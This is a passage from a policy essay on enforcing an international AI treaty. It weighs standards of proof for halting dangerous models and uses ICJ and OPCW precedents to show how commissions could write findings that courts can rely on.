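The ICJ would probably want "convincing" evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, the same standard it applied to Ukraine's discrimination claims. Failing to halt a model is a serious charge, but it isn't obviously as grave as genocide. A commission finding based on reasonable grounds would not be enough by itself, so the judges would look at the test results and logs behind it.

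The treaty's drafters could avoid much of this difficulty by writing the lower standard into the duty, so that a state must halt a model whenever there are *reasonable grounds to believe* that it has crossed the threshold. The judges would still have to be convinced, but only that such grounds existed. Good tests, honestly reported, would usually prove that, even if the model later turned out to be weaker than it had seemed. However, a state could then break the treaty by refusing to halt a harmless model, and governments might not agree to that unless the halt was short.

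They would also have to separate what a model can do from the harm it might cause. An expert can test whether the model is able to break into a network, but no test can prove that criminals will steal it and use it to shut down a power grid next year. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If judges read an AI treaty the same way, State B could not win until the disaster had happened. The duty to halt should therefore depend on the model's capability alone.

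An honest answer to some questions is a range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate for Anthropic, which was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a treaty set its limit at twice the earlier pace, this estimate would leave a court about evenly divided on whether the limit had been exceeded. If the limit were 1.2 times, the whole range would be above it. An evaluator who reported only "about twice as fast" would omit the range, which the court would need to decide the case.

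### The chemical weapons team

The nearest technical precedent is the Investigation and Identification Team of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's member states decided in 2018 to create the team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, after Russia blocked the renewal of an earlier joint OPCW-UN investigation in 2017. A separate OPCW fact-finding mission determines whether a chemical weapon was used, and the team then tries to identify who used it. The team's standard of proof is reasonable grounds.

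In April 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah with sarin and chlorine in March 2017. Syria had refused to co-operate with the investigators, who compared witness accounts with munition remains and laboratory results, including the sarin's chemical profile. A chemical profile does not depend on anyone's memory, and neither does a log of an AI model's actions.

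After the report, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to take certain steps, including declaring the facilities involved. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights. A political body thus imposed a penalty based on a finding made on reasonable grounds, and could reverse it later. An AI treaty could work the same way.

No international court appears to have based a judgment on one of the team's attributions. One likely reason is that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the ICJ to hear a dispute only if both states agree, and an accused state has little reason to agree. The team's record shows that governments will act on a technical body's findings made on reasonable grounds, but it doesn't show whether judges would accept those findings or whether they would survive cross-examination.

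The OPCW also requires its staff to preserve their information and share it with the UN mechanism that collects evidence on crimes in Syria for criminal trials, an arrangement that would help in court. The Myanmar mission and the IIMM had a similar relationship.

### How to write a trigger finding

The commission should write each finding so that a judge can use it without having to trust the rest of the report. One of its findings in the made-up case might read:

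> Between 3 and 9 March, the model identified in annex 2 broke into the test network in 11 of 12 runs. The commission is at least 95% confident that the model can do this in more than half of attempts when nobody is watching the network. It is about 70% confident that the same is true when a security team is watching, because only four runs included a team and the model succeeded in three of them. The commission has not counted two further runs in which a fault gave the model a password.

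This supports a finding, on reasonable grounds, that the model has crossed the treaty's threshold, but it is unlikely to convince the ICJ. It also shows that the most useful next step is to do more runs with a security team. Readers would know neither of these things if the commissioners had written only that they had "reasonable grounds to believe the model has crossed the threshold".

Five rules would make such a finding easier to defend:

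- *State the confidence of each finding separately.* The test results, the model's general ability and the likely harm need separate estimates, with reasons.
- *Preserve the model and the logs.* The commission should record the model's hash on the day of the test and require the developer to keep an identical copy, along with the tools around it. A neutral body could hold a sealed copy of the logs so that neither state can alter them.
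- *List the evidence rejected.* This includes failed runs, faulty runs and outside reports that the commissioners didn't believe. Otherwise a reader cannot tell 11 successes in 12 runs from the best 11 in 50.
- *Make the authors available for questioning.* Their contracts and the treaty should oblige them to testify about their methods, including after the commission has closed. The people who ran the tests will usually be more useful than the chair.
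- *Have a second body collect evidence to a higher standard.* It should start as soon as the commission reports, and use testers and tasks of its own. If it only reviews the commission's logs, it can catch mistakes in the analysis but not in the tests.

The second body is the most expensive of these and probably the most valuable. The commission's members might resist it because a contradictory result would embarrass them, which is a reason to give it a separate staff and budget from the start.

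Governments would have to pay for all this before knowing whether they would need it, and few experts are qualified to do the work. A smaller treaty organisation might manage only the first three rules, which cost little. A court could make up for the absence of some of the others by appointing its own expert.

### What if there is no time?

A careful report, however, may come too late when a model is dangerous. In July 2026, the UN panel made a similar point about AI policy in general, warning that governments that wait for clear evidence may lose their chance to act (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). If a commission spent six months listing the evidence it had rejected, thieves might copy the model before the report was finished.

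Good records need not take that long. AISI published its results, with a technical report and the setup error disclosed, 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Building the network took five months, but a commission can do that before anyone has a dangerous model to test. Software can save the logs and the hash automatically. But redoing faulty runs, interviewing the developer's staff and commissioning independent tests can easily take months, so the objection is right about some of the most useful work.

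The treaty can use different standards for an interim halt and a final ruling, as the ICJ already does with provisional measures. How sure a decision-maker should be before ordering a halt depends on how much damage each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that wrongly allowing a dangerous model to run would do 20 times as much damage as wrongly pausing a safe one for two months. A pause is then worth ordering if the chance that the model is dangerous is more than 1 in 21, or about 5%. If a permanent ban on a safe model would do as much damage as letting a dangerous one run, a ban is worth imposing only if that chance is above 50%.

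Nobody knows precisely how great the potential damage is, so people who fear AI can justify stopping almost anything by assuming it is enormous. The minimum standard of proof, even for a pause, should therefore remain reasonable grounds, which a general argument that AI is dangerous would not meet.

Even an interim order from the ICJ could be too slow, since The Gambia waited about ten weeks for one. Letting the commission's finding start the pause automatically would be faster. State A could then ask the Court to lift the pause, which would expire after perhaps 60 days unless the commission showed it had new evidence or was close to finishing its tests. An expiry date would also give the commission a reason to do the slower work promptly, because a government that already has its pause may otherwise lose interest in whether it was justified.

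A court can make some orders at once, such as requiring a developer to preserve a model and its logs. The developer loses very little by complying, and without the model and logs nobody may be able to find out later whether the commission was right.
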